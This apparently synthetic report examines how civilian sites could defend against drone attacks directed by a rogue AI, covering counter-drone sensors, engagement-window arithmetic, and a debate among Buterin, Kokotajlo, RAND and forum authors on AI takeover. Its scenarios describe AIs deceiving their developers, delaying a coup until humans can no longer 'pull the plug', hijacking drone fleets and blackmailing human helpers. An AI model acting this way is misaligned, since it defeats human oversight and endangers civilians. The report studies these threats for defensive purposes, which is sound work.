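# Protecting civilian infrastructure from drone attacks directed by AI

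## Drones, the sites at risk, and how a counter-drone defence works

A drone is an aircraft with no one on board. Official texts call it an unmanned aircraft system, or UAS, because the aircraft depends on other equipment. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) lists five parts: the aircraft's hardware, its software, the network link, the ground control station and any cloud service behind them. A counter-drone system (C-UAS in official texts) is the equipment and people that detect, track and identify a drone near a protected place and, where the law allows, stop it.

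In their war, Russia and Ukraine both use drones to attack infrastructure. Ukrainian forces attacked a power station in southern Russia on 26 November 2026, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drones Strike Power Plant in Nevinnomyssk, Southern Russia* (2026). A day later, Euronews reported deadly Russian drone strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure in *Russian drone strikes hit Ukraine's energy, rail and civilian infrastructure, causing deaths* (2026). The following night, more than 460 drones headed for the Moscow area, according to the mayor's count in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russia Downs Hundreds of Drones Headed for Moscow* (2026).

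States carry out those attacks, and military air defences respond to them. In peacetime, most drone flights near infrastructure are probably harmless and lawful, according to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in its *Suspicious Unmanned Aircraft System Activity Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators* (2025). *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a US government projection of 2.6 million commercial drones by 2035, three times the present number. A civilian defence therefore has to identify the rare hostile drone among a growing number of ordinary ones.

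The sites have little in common. A stadium packs a crowd into a small space for a few hours. An airport covers a large area, and even an unarmed drone there can endanger an airliner. Thomä, Sommerkorn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Sensor Integrated Sensing and Communication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* that energy, communications and transport facilities often have little protection and are scattered across the countryside. They add that existing air traffic control cannot monitor low airspace everywhere because of regulation, cost and limited radar coverage. Sites therefore generally need their own sensors to detect what is flying nearby.

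### Types of drone

Three types of drone matter most for these sites. They differ in who steers the aircraft and in how it finds its way.

Small commercial quadcopters have four rotors and a camera, and people buy them for photography, inspection and farming. The pilot normally steers over a radio link and watches video sent back from the camera. Satellite navigation, such as GPS, lets the aircraft hold its position in wind or follow a route the pilot has drawn on a map. A quadcopter can hover, and the fastest consumer models reach about 24 metres per second (m/s).

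First-person-view drones, or FPVs, come from hobby drone racing. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the aircraft and steers by eye, so the drone doesn't need satellite navigation. Racing models exceed 45 m/s. Both armies in Ukraine use FPVs in very large numbers as cheap guided missiles. Most are controlled by radio, but some are controlled through a fibre-optic cable that trails behind them, and others can complete the last part of the flight using onboard image recognition. Control by fibre and mobile phone network is becoming more common, according to the US Department of Defense's *Counter-UAS Operations*.

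Long-range one-way attack drones look more like small aeroplanes. The best known is the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which has a wingspan of about two metres, flies at a little over 50 m/s and can travel more than 1,000 kilometres. It usually has no pilot and uses satellite navigation to follow a route set before launch. Faster versions now have jet engines, and Ukraine said in late November 2026 that it had shot one down with a laser for the first time (Euronews, *Russia downs drones as Kyiv reports first jet drone shot down*, 2026). Anyone can buy a quadcopter, but few groups other than states and well-supplied armed organisations have these long-range aircraft.

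A self-guided drone is one that can finish its flight without a radio link to a pilot. It may belong to any of the three types, and it need not be sophisticated. Shrestha and colleagues call a drone automatic if it can carry out a pre-planned flight without human intervention, which many ordinary commercial models can do. An AI pilot can also choose a route or react to changes during the flight.

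### From detection to countermeasure

*Counter-UAS Selection Considerations* (2025), a briefing for agencies about to buy counter-drone systems, divides the work of such a system into four steps: detecting, tracking, identifying and mitigating, which means acting against the drone. The briefing comes from the National Urban Security Technology Laboratory (NUSTL), a US government laboratory that tests equipment for police and fire services. Someone also has to decide whether to act after a drone is identified, which adds a fifth step before mitigation.

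**Detection.** A detection means only that a possible drone is present. Depending on its settings, a system may also report birds and airliners. Most systems combine two or more of four kinds of sensor.

Radio-frequency sensors detect the signals between a drone and its controller and compare them with a library of signals from known models. They can often locate the pilot as well as the drone. They cannot detect a drone that transmits nothing, and they may fail to identify one whose signal is not in the library.

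Radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes, so it can detect a drone that sends no signals of its own. Manufacturers on NUSTL's list claim ranges of about 1 to 10 kilometres against small drones. But small drones reflect little and fly low, where buildings, trees and terrain hide them. The echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so radar can detect an aircraft that reflects a tenth as much as another at only a little over half the range. Radar also has difficulty with a drone that hovers or moves only vertically, according to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Detection* (2019), an older guide from the US aviation regulator.

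Cameras, including infrared ones, let a person see what the object is and perhaps what it carries. They need a clear line of sight, and operators usually use them to confirm what another sensor has found. The FAA warns that a bird or a passing aeroplane can draw a camera off its target.

Microphones can pick up a drone's rotors even when it has no radio link or something blocks the view, but their range is short. *DroneShield-AI* (2026), a paper on combining sensors, cites detection at up to 80 metres and false alarm rates of 8 to 15% in realistic surroundings, and names city noise as a particular weakness. In *EchoHawk* (Shulman, 2026), a neural network did better on recorded sound, catching about 94% of one-second drone clips while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. A 1% rate would still produce 36 false alarms an hour if a system judged every second separately, so a practical system has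 to wait for several suspicious seconds in a row or for a second sensor to confirm the detection.

**Tracking.** Operators need a track, which is a series of position reports over time, to aim a camera or a countermeasure. Trials suggest that tracking is harder than sales material implies. One short-range radar that NUSTL tested located the drone at least once in 65% of flights and reported its position for 54% of the time that the drone was in line of sight. Another located the drone in 53% of flights but reported its position for only about 6% of the time in line of sight. A third system paired a rotating radar, which held a track for 17% of the observation time, with a camera, which held one for 7%. These results cover particular products, and performance depends heavily on the surroundings. A radar that works well on the US southern border may perform poorly among tall buildings, according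 to HSToday's *S&T Lab Works With State and Local Agencies to Counter Drones*.

**Identification.** NUSTL distinguishes classification from identification, which vendors often conflate. Classification puts the drone in a broad group, such as its type or manufacturer, while identification finds the exact model or even the individual radio modem. CISA also suggests receivers for Remote ID, the signal a compliant drone uses to broadcast its identity and position. The FAA stated in 2019 that detection systems could not determine intent or the level of threat, and identifying a drone still does not reveal either. A security officer has to infer both from the flight path, the load and the circumstances.

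**Decision.** Someone must then judge whether the drone is dangerous, whether acting would put bystanders at greater risk, and whether the law permits it. In the United States, the site operator (the company or public body that runs the site) can seldom give the order to act. Software can take over some of the routine work. Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the US military's counter-drone body, distinguishes such automation from autonomy in its 2026 handbook and expects autonomous systems to have less latitude in homeland protection than in combat, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around Five First Principles*. A civilian defence will probably keep a person in this step, who will need time to decide.

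**Countermeasure.** The legal term for acting against a drone in flight is mitigation, which covers disrupting, seizing, disabling or destroying it. Electronic countermeasures jam the drone's radio or satellite signals, send it false ones, or take over its control link. Physical countermeasures act on the aircraft itself, using nets, guns, interceptor drones, missiles, lasers or high-power microwaves. According to NUSTL, US state and local responders most often find the pilot on the ground instead and ask for the drone to land.

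### The engagement window

All five steps have to fit into the time between detecting a drone and the last moment at which stopping it still protects the site. This is the engagement window. For a drone that flies straight at the site at constant speed:

engagement window = (detection range − minimum safe distance) ÷ speed

The minimum safe distance is the closest a drone can come down to the site without harming it. Suppose a sensor detects a quadcopter at 2 kilometres, the safe distance is 200 metres and the drone flies at 20 m/s. The defenders have 1,800 ÷ 20 = 90 seconds to bring it down. If the sensor detects the drone at 1 kilometre and it flies at 40 m/s, a realistic speed for an FPV, they have 800 ÷ 40 = 20 seconds. Doubling the speed alone would cut the time from 90 seconds to 45, and halving the detection range alone would cut it to 40.

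Sensors take time to report a drone after it comes into range. In NUSTL's trials, one radio-frequency sensor took a median of 3 seconds to locate a drone in line of sight, while two radars took 31 and 122 seconds. If the ranges in the two cases are those at which the drone first comes into view, this delay reduces the time available to respond by the same amount.

| Delay before the sensor locates the drone | Slow drone, in view at 2 km | Fast drone, in view at 1 km |
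|---|---|---|
| None | 90 s | 20 s |
| 3 s (radio-frequency sensor) | 87 s | 17 s |
| 31 s (first radar) | 59 s | none |
| 122 s (second radar) | none | none |

This is a rough guide, since test flights may not resemble a straight attack run. But the sensor with the shortest delay works only if the drone is transmitting. Defenders would have to fall back on radar, cameras and microphones against a self-guided drone.

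Crowds also shorten the window. NUSTL measured radio noise inside a stadium and found that it rose by 10 decibels, or tenfold, during an event. NUSTL expects this to cut a radio-frequency sensor's range to about 30% of normal. A sensor that normally reaches 5 kilometres would then reach 1.5, and the window against a drone flying at 20 m/s would fall from 240 seconds to 65.

The number of drones matters as much as speed. If a countermeasure needs 15 seconds for each drone, it can deal with six in a 90-second window but only one in a 20-second window. A defence is saturated when more drones arrive than it can engage in time. Adding countermeasures or using methods that affect several aircraft at once raises the limit, but the people who track the drones and decide how to respond may then become the bottleneck.

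### Attacks directed by an AI

In an AI-directed attack, an AI does the planning, the coordination or the piloting, with or without human helpers. The definition covers a terrorist who uses AI software to fly a drone. It also covers a rogue AI, which is an AI system that pursues its own aims outside the control of its developers and users. The rogue case is harder in one respect, because there may be no person behind the attack whom police can arrest or threats can deter.

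Small Wars Journal's *Rethinking Counter-UAS* (2026) describes how the task force handbook divides a drone threat into four components: person, platform, process and payload. The three forms of AI-directed attack below change different components and could occur together.

An AI could choose the target and timing of an attack and persuade, pay or deceive people into obtaining and flying the drones. At the site, this would look much like a human-led attack. The drones would be of the same kinds, there may well be a radio link, and police may find a pilot at the other end of it. But arresting the pilot would not remove the AI, which could look for another, and the helpers might not know whom they were working for. Helpers can also refuse, make mistakes or go to the police, so police could uncover the plan through ordinary investigation before any drone takes off.

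An AI that pilots or coordinates drones may run on the aircraft or on a computer elsewhere. Manually flown drones need roughly one skilled pilot for each aircraft in the air. Pre-programmed routes reduce the need for pilots, but the drones then cannot respond to what the defenders do. An AI could in principle fly many drones at once, time them to arrive together and redirect them, which would make them more likely to overwhelm the defences. If the AI runs on board, there may be no radio signal to detect and no pilot to find, so responders would lose the method they use most. If it runs elsewhere, the drones need a link to it, which defenders can look for. An attacker would also find coordination difficult. Butler and colleagues, writing about delivery and inspection fleets, warn that fleet software that works in simulation can oscillate or lock up with real aircraft.

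An AI could hijack drones that a delivery firm, a farm or an inspection company already flies. Shrestha and colleagues catalogue weaknesses in every part of a drone system, some of which would let an intruder take complete control. Human hackers could exploit them too, but an AI might do so faster and against many aircraft at once. Investigators would have no suspicious purchase to notice, because the AI would be using drones that others already own. The drone may be registered, broadcast a valid identity and have permission to be near the site, so defenders who identify it correctly could wrongly assume it is safe. A hijacked drone was built for its owner's work and would usually carry a camera or a parcel, which limits the harm it could do in most places, though less so near an airport runway.

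Civilian counter-drone systems were developed to deal with a person who flies one or a few drones over a radio link and usually means no harm. How well could the defences that civilian sites have, or could legally obtain and afford, protect them against an attack planned or flown by an AI outside human control?

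## Three views on whether civilian sites could be defended

Nobody has had to defend a power station or a stadium against an AI outside human control. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) point out that there are no historical examples of an AI takeover, so people have to argue from extrapolation, analogy and thought experiments. Some writers think defenders could keep pace if they too had powerful AI. Others expect the most capable AI to keep its advantage over everyone else. A third group would focus less on stopping drones in the last minutes of flight and more on securing robots beforehand and recovering afterwards.

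Most of this writing is about whether an AI could take over the world, with only occasional discussion of drones and civilian sites. An argument that is persuasive about takeover may not show whether an airport could be defended.

### Defence can keep pace

AI 2027 is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the worse of its two endings, a superintelligent AI (one much better than the best human at every mental task) deceives the company and government that depend on it. Its successor, Consensus-1, gains control of the world and kills humanity in 2030.

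Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, replied that July in *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025). He expects slower progress than the scenario describes, but he accepts its assumptions for the sake of argument and disputes the last step, in which the AI kills everyone quickly and easily.

He assumes that both sides would gain powerful AI. In his reading, the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous economic and destructive power while everyone else's defences stay about as good as they are now. He thinks this is inconsistent with the cures for cancer and ageing that the scenario also includes by 2029. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories and solar panels by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters. By the same logic, it could put radars and cameras at the many sites that have none.

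Buterin uses disease to make the argument, because the AI in the scenario kills with germs. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, quick warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5), which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. These are rough guesses, but they explain why he puts so much faith in partial defences.

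The layers' effects multiply like this only if the layers work independently, but a self-guided drone would defeat radio-frequency sensors, jamming of the control link and the search for a pilot all at once.

Buterin says little about drones. He concedes that his argument about disease does not cover the mosquito-sized killer drones that appear in the scenario from 2029. He answers that such drones could not deliver a sudden and complete victory, and that it is easier to see how people could defend against them with similar means. This part of his argument matters most to a site operator but has the least support, because he offers no design, cost or trial result for such a defense.

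Buterin also argues that defenders need not win outright. He thinks a high probability of even partial failure would strongly deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, because it has a lot to lose. If he is right, a counter-drone system that stops only some of the drones still has value, because it makes the result of an attack harder to predict.

This kind of deterrence depends on the AI having something to lose. Otto and SammyDMartin think an AI might gamble on a small chance of success if it expects its developers to delete or replace it. It might also overestimate its strength, or want something less than world control. They describe a "blitz" in which such an AI attacks power, finance and communications through existing weaknesses, extorts money, and pays or blackmails people to build robots for it. A civilian site would be more likely to face this attacker than the patient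 superintelligence of AI 2027. Buterin's deterrent would be weakest against this attacker, but ordinary defences would be more likely to beat it.

Buterin says that success rests on three preconditions:

1. Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, including defence against drones, and the dominant AI does not control them all.
2. The dominant AI cannot hack the defences of every country or city and switch them off at once.
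3. It does not control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare.

Buterin thinks physical security could end up under central or local control. Some countries have centralised police and others have local forces, and governments that must rebuild physical security for an age of AI could buy everything from one contractor or combine local and open-source technology. He thinks people simply need to get this choice right. A national counter-drone network with one supplier could share drone tracks between sites and would probably be cheaper to run, but one intrusion might disable detection at every site. Separate systems would not all share the same flaw, but each small operator would have to maintain its own.

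His confidence about hacking comes from expecting that software developers will eventually have superintelligent bug-finders and use them to find flaws before they release a product. In the short run, an attacker who alone had such a tool would discover many flaws. He admits that his prediction is more optimistic than the usual view among cybersecurity experts. The safer software would also take years to reach the radars and cameras already installed at sites, unless their makers keep updating them.

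On public information, he hopes for more varied media and for AI assistants that are loyal to their individual users. If that can't be achieved in time, he would settle for giving such assistants to the politicians, officials and programmers who make the main decisions.

Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", meaning that he would make the world less vulnerable instead of relying on one power to watch everybody. This is partly because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and turn it against its owners. In a 2024 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, he asked whether every home and village could have its own solar power and be able to grow more food. He was more cautious about military technology, because people who build a weapon for one war cannot know who will use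 it in the next. That caution applies to some counter-drone equipment, such as interceptor drones.

Not everyone who wants to reduce catastrophic risks agrees with this emphasis on technology. The EA Forum post *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1* argues that speeding up defensive technology brings its own risks, and that more effort should go into the political institutions that investigate threats, stop them and maintain alliances. Buterin himself calls his arguments speculative and accepts that many of his measures may be unrealistic on a short timetable.

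### The attacker keeps the advantage

In AI 2027, drones are weapons that governments order. In 2027 a US company finds evidence that its best AI is working against it, but a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the AI. The AI then builds a successor to serve its own aims. In 2028 this successor persuades the US military that China is developing terrifying drones, robots and missiles, while Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the US. Both governments set up special zones where AI directs factory construction, and by the end of the year the factories produce a million robots a month.

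By 2029 the two arsenals include insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers and bird-sized drones that hunt the insects. The AIs then propose a peace deal under which Consensus-1 replaces them both. In 2030 Consensus-1 releases biological weapons in major cities, and drones kill the few survivors.

The AI in this scenario acquires its drones legally and openly, and by the time it uses them against civilians, it has captured the governments that would have organised a defence. Nobody uses drones to black out a city, and better airport radar would change nothing. The scenario therefore supports only the limited claim that site defences are of little use against an AI that already controls the state. It is a poor guide to an attack by a weaker AI with a few hundred hijacked drones.

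The scenario also includes an example of the deterrence Buterin describes. In late 2027 the AI could perhaps stage a coup, but it holds back because humans could probably still "pull the plug". Instead, it gathers influence until that danger has passed. Deterrence gives people more than two years, during which they build robots for the AI.

Its authors do not offer this as a firm prediction. They explored many other versions, and they compare guessing a superhuman AI's strategy to guessing the moves of a far better chess player. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has also imagined a swarm of "millions or billions of fully automated armed drones", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. He was worried about states commanding such a swarm, but an AI that had captured a state could command it too.

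In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI. He and other readers responded to the essay in the comments.

**The size of the forces.** Kokotajlo agrees that Buterin's preconditions could prevent a sudden and total victory for the AI, but he does not think they would stop it from winning a longer war. He writes that even if France had a power grid and a network that no superintelligence could hack, it would still have to defeat a huge force of robots and drones built in American and Chinese factories.

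Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, reads the precondition about local control as Buterin's answer to this problem. If separate AIs ran separate police forces, no single AI would command all the force even within one country. Finnveden doubts that police AIs could compete with a national military. Even if several companies supplied AI to different military units, all of those AIs might be misaligned, meaning they have aims their makers did not intend, and they might join forces.

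Tom Davidson, who is more hopeful, asks why AIs would side with each other rather than with humans. A single AI that changed sides could expose the rest. He adds that humans can back their promises with courts and contracts, while an AI breaking the law to seize power has less to offer as a guarantee. Finnveden favours offering AIs such deals but doubts that they would reliably prevent a takeover.

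**Who builds the defences.** Abram Demski notes in the same discussion that, in the world of AI 2027, AIs would develop the defensive technology and the best AIs would all be allies. They could fail to develop a defence that stood in their way, or develop a poor version of it. Davidson thinks this would be risky for the AIs, because a company could ask human experts for the 50 most promising defensive ideas and compare their list with the AI's own. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo replies that the AI could fund many impressive projects and neglect only those that would stop it, and that people would never agree on what the gaps meant.

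Buyers of counter-drone equipment can test it by flying drones at it, as the US government's urban security laboratory does. Such tests would expose a system that works badly, but probably not a hidden flaw that the designer could trigger later.

Kokotajlo accepts that a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular form of attack if it prepared carefully. He fears that it would come too late, since even a six-month lead is probably too large for the defenders to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several US companies were within three months of the leader and at least one had a trustworthy AI, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. Davidson answers that a takeover and the physical defences against it would both take years to prepare, so six months should matter less. But slow construction could also help an attacker, because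 the defenders would have to equip thousands of civilian sites and the attacker could look for those still waiting.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, doubts that people build defences in time even when they can. He asks where the AI is that talks people out of delusions caused by AI, and why nobody built it first. He also says that even Covid-19 did not lead to massive investment in fast defences against the next pandemic.

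Kokotajlo also challenges the preference for protecting potential victims over stopping attackers. He argues that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because it isn't feasible to give everyone body armour. He would judge each threat separately, and for superintelligence he would put the main effort into making sure that whichever AIs are strongest can be trusted. Most airports and stadiums are also hard to armour, so his argument is a serious objection to relying on passive protection such as walls, nets, spacing and spare parts, which limit damage without stopping a drone in the air.

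### Lawful defenders and the single domain theorem

Otto and SammyDMartin add that even if defenders had an equally capable AI, they would still be at a disadvantage because the attacker would have more options. A defensive AI that does what its controllers intend has to stay within the law, because those people or organisations are legally liable for breaking it. A rogue AI can copy itself onto any server it can hack, spend stolen money, and hire or manipulate people.

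The post recognises that lawful defenders have advantages as well, such as public credibility, staff, money and the cooperation of the authorities. How much an AI could do would depend on whose AI it was. The authors describe five legal forms:

- A security company can protect its client's own systems but has few powers beyond them.
- A police force has wider powers, but only on its own territory and only once someone breaks the law.
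- An army can act abroad under the law of war, though normally not against its own citizens.
- A security service can act in secret, at the risk of escalation if another state finds out.
- An AI that had taken over the functions of a state could do anything the constitution allows.

Like the security company, most site operators can watch and harden their own property but can seldom act against a drone overhead. The rogue AI can act without permission, while a police force that has to wait for an offence may lose much of the time it has to stop a drone whose approach looks lawful.

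The legal argument is persuasive within its limits, and legislators can reduce the defender's legal handicap, unlike an attacker's speed or numbers. But Otto and SammyDMartin warn that looser rules for defensive AI could threaten citizens or make their lives worse. Jammers and falling drones can also harm the people the defense is meant to protect.

In the "Swiss cheese" model of layered defence, each layer has holes, but the next layer covers most of them. The post describes an exception, which it calls the single domain theorem. The whole defence fails if the attacker can win in just one domain, such as hacking, manipulation or weapons research, and that win is sufficient for takeover. One possible example in the post is an AI that persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again.

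The theorem is true almost by definition, because it assumes that the victory is enough for takeover. It is harder to show that any particular victory would be enough. Losing one site would not be enough. A drone attack on a full stadium could kill many people, and an attack on a power station could leave a region without electricity, but the government, the police and the armed forces would survive both.

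Losing a whole kind of site is a harder case. Water, hospitals and communications would soon fail if drones disabled most of a country's large power stations. That would be a national catastrophe, and it could help an AI that was also attacking in other ways. But destroying the grid would not put the AI in charge of the country, and an AI that runs in data centres would itself need a protected electricity supply or a safe base abroad.

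The AI might instead hit one site and threaten more attacks unless people obey it. This comes closest to the example in the post. Drones seem less suited to extortion than a weapon of mass destruction, because each strike does limited damage and gives the defenders a chance to learn.

An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on how many sites it needs to hit. Suppose a country has 20 similar sites, each with a 95% chance of stopping an attack, and the AI attacks all of them. If it needs to get through at only one, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If each site has only a 50% chance of stopping an attack but the AI needs to disable at least 15, it succeeds only about 2% of the time. The first case fits an attacker who wants to cause terror, and the second is closer to the case of one who wants to cripple a country.

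Both results assume that each site's defense succeeds or fails independently. If all 20 sites used the same software and the AI found a way to switch it off, the same attack could succeed at all of them. Buterin's preconditions about local control and hacking therefore matter even for readers who doubt the rest of his case.

Buterin has disputed the idea behind the theorem in more general terms. In the 2024 interview he said that attackers having the advantage in one domain "isn't a failure condition", because stronger defences elsewhere can make up for it. He argued that although cannon favoured the attacker, it is not clear that warfare as a whole favours attackers more than it did 1,000 years ago. A reader commenting on the interview objected that good cybersecurity does nothing to stop a biological weapon.

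Both have a point, because a strong defence in one domain makes up for a weak one in another only when the attack depends on the stronger domain. Good cybersecurity can make up for a weak defence at the site if the AI has to break into delivery drones to hijack them, but not if human helpers buy the drones.

Otto and SammyDMartin are less pessimistic than their theorem may suggest. In a table they call speculative, they rate the biological domain as strongly favourable to attackers and the cyber domain as moderately so. They rate physical defence, which includes counter-drone technology, as "context dependent". They say the balance will depend on coverage, the speed of sensors and responses, how fast defenders can buy equipment, and whether someone invents new weapons. They recommend many overlapping layers of defence and conclude that the overall balance is uncertain.

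### Secure the robots first and prepare to recover

Defenders who wait for a drone to arrive lose most of the time they had to stop it. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the US research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) look at a much earlier stage. They expect millions of drones, self-driving vehicles and other robots to be in daily use, all running software that an adversary might hack. They worry most about what would happen if someone then developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. An AGI could hijack large numbers of robots and direct them skilfully, so a single software update might turn ordinary machines into weapons.

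The danger, in their analysis, depends on who is behind the attack and how far it goes. Their examples, in shortened form, are these:

| Who directs the robots | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Stalking, extortion | Isolated assaults | A mass-casualty event | None listed |
| Organised groups | Threats against opponents | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
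| Adversary states | Threats against leaders and their families | A continuing campaign | An insurgency | General warfare |

The table has no separate row for a rogue AI, but Vermeer and colleagues write in their text that a misaligned AGI could coordinate large-scale attacks on critical infrastructure, which puts it alongside the adversary states. A weaker rogue AI with a few human helpers would fit better in one of the other rows.

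Their main example is an imagined attack on the neighbouring ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Hijacked drones, vehicles and other robots cause fires and explosions, while other machines delay the emergency services. The attack endangers about a million people who live or work nearby and disrupts a third of the country's container shipping capacity. It also destroys public trust in robots, just when they may be needed for repairs. If robots have taken over most repair work by then, too few people may be trained to do it by hand.

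Drones are only one part of that attack. A perfect counter-drone system at the ports would not stop the ground vehicles, but better security in the robots could protect against all of them. This is the best reason to start with the robots' security, and it holds even if AGI is a long way off.

Vermeer and colleagues arrange their safeguards as a pyramid. The base is safe design, which means that a robot that malfunctions should fail gradually and move to a place where it can do no harm, and that people should monitor the important steps of any hazardous operation. The middle layer is security against tampering and hacking. The top layer is laws and incentives, ranging from liability for manufacturers to bans on the most dangerous combinations of features.

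The paper gives examples of rules that would apply to drones:

- Drones would carry receivers for warning signals that keep them away from other aircraft and from vulnerable sites, such as refineries.
- They would accept wireless commands only from authorised sources, and new software only through a cable at an authorised charging station.
- Narrow AI built for navigation would control them, with AGI banned from that role.
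- A malfunctioning drone would follow a fixed order of priorities: avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, then go to a safe place to shut down.
- Drones would broadcast their location and status.

Such rules could prevent an attack before the engagement window opens. If a drone's own software keeps it out of a protected area, nobody has to detect it or decide whether to shoot it down. The authors also recommend giving each robot only the abilities it needs, since a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid.

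The weakness of this approach is that it depends on people following the rules. Vermeer and colleagues say that safe design is mainly a principle for responsible companies, that malicious builders would ignore a ban, and that even honest ones might satisfy its wording while missing its purpose. Inspectors would struggle to check so many machines. Vermeer and colleagues also exclude robots that an enemy state builds for its own use in war, and they find few, if any, restrictions without an economic cost. Their safeguards would therefore work best against the hijacking of ordinary drones, less well against helpers who buy a compliant drone and leave it unmodified, and very little against people who build their own.

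Central control could also create a new danger. If authorised people can order every drone away from a site or into a safe shutdown, a rogue AI that gained the same access could command all those drones or ground them. Buterin warns more generally that a powerful AI could subvert top-down defences. RAND's proposals would need separate keys for different operators, or something similar, to avoid this danger.

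The RAND paper adds little on recovery beyond the possible shortage of repair workers. If a power company can restore supply in days, though, an attack on its equipment achieves less, and an attacker has less reason to try. *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* includes a related argument about nuclear war. Buterin expects broken supply chains to kill more people than the explosions would. Local sources of power and food would reduce those deaths whatever caused the disruption, so nobody would have to predict the weapon. Recovery helps with damage to services and equipment, but it does nothing for a crowd in a stadium, where the defenders must prevent the attack or stop it in time.

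### Shared ground and points of dispute

The writers agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Buterin and Kokotajlo both think that slower AI progress would leave more time to build defences, and both reject the idea that the only way forward is to build one dominant AI and hope it is trustworthy. Kokotajlo also expects real events to be messier than AI 2027 describes. Buterin, RAND and the EA Forum authors all include better software and hardware security in their plans. Vermeer and colleagues want institutions in place before the technology arrives, because setting them up afterwards would probably be too late. None of the writers would rely on point defence alone, which means defending one site against what is already flying at it.

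Part of their disagreement comes from imagining different attackers. Kokotajlo has in mind a superintelligence with an army, while RAND's robots are mostly civilian machines that someone has hijacked. For civilian sites, the remaining disputes turn on questions that evidence can at least partly answer:

- Could a rogue AI obtain drones and direct them before it controls a state? If it could do so only through human helpers or hijacked fleets, RAND's safeguards and ordinary police work would count for more.
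- Can defenders stop drones that fly without a radio link? Buterin's hope of symmetrical defence depends on it.
- Would someone with legal authority be able to act within the engagement window? If not, the handicap that Otto and SammyDMartin describe would decide many attacks before the quality of the equipment mattered.
- Could civilian sites use military defences, at a price their operators or governments would pay?
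- How much damage could a power grid or an airport absorb and still recover? The more it could absorb, the more sites an attacker would have to hit, and the less would depend on stopping every drone.

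## Could a rogue AI obtain drones, direct them and disable the defences?

To attack a site with drones, a rogue AI would have to obtain them, find people or robots to handle them, pilot and coordinate them, and keep all this secret until the attack. There is public evidence on each step, but most of it comes from tests of one ability at a time, so it shows which steps are hard but not whether an AI could complete them all.

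### Getting the aircraft

An AI could hijack drones or buy them, and some are cheap. OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person* describes a consumer drone that followed someone around a house using software written by publicly available AI models. Current models can probably handle ordinary trading too, since Anthropic has had them run a small shop. But the AI would still need money and somebody to receive the parcels.

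Hijacking would give a rogue AI aircraft that someone else has already bought, charged and serviced. A case made public in February 2026 shows how one fault can expose a whole fleet. Sammy Azdoufal, a developer, used an AI coding tool to write an app for his robot vacuum cleaner, made by the drone manufacturer DJI. The app gave him access to about 6,700 vacuums in 24 countries, according to TechSpot. The servers that controlled the vacuums also controlled several thousand portable power stations, bringing the total to more than 10,000 devices.

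DJI's central server for its ROMO robot vacuums checked that a user was a customer but not which devices that user owned, according to DroneXL (2026). One customer's program collected over 100,000 messages in nine minutes. The OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026) reports that the fault allowed outsiders to control the vacuums and use their cameras and microphones. DJI has since fixed it.

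Azdoufal found the fault by accident and meant no harm. Commercial drone operators may protect their aircraft better, and would probably notice them leaving their routes. But Azdoufal didn't have to break into the vacuums one by one, and an AI tool helped him with the programming. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* warns that such tools make it easier for people with less technical knowledge to exploit software flaws. An AI that searched for these flaws deliberately would have a better chance of finding one, which is why RAND's *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* proposes restricting who can send commands to a robot.

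### People and robots to handle them

Someone has to unpack, charge and launch any drone that the AI has not hijacked. Human helpers seem most likely to do this, and they would not need much skill. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an experiment from August 2025 in which two teams of Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, worked with a robot dog. The team that could ask Claude, the company's AI model, got more done and worked faster than the team that had only the internet. But these employees knew what they were working on and wanted to succeed, unlike helpers whom an AI had deceived or blackmailed.

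Robots would be more obedient, but they are still clumsy. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave general-purpose models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each of ten household and industrial tasks five times and could keep its notes and code. It then tried each task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

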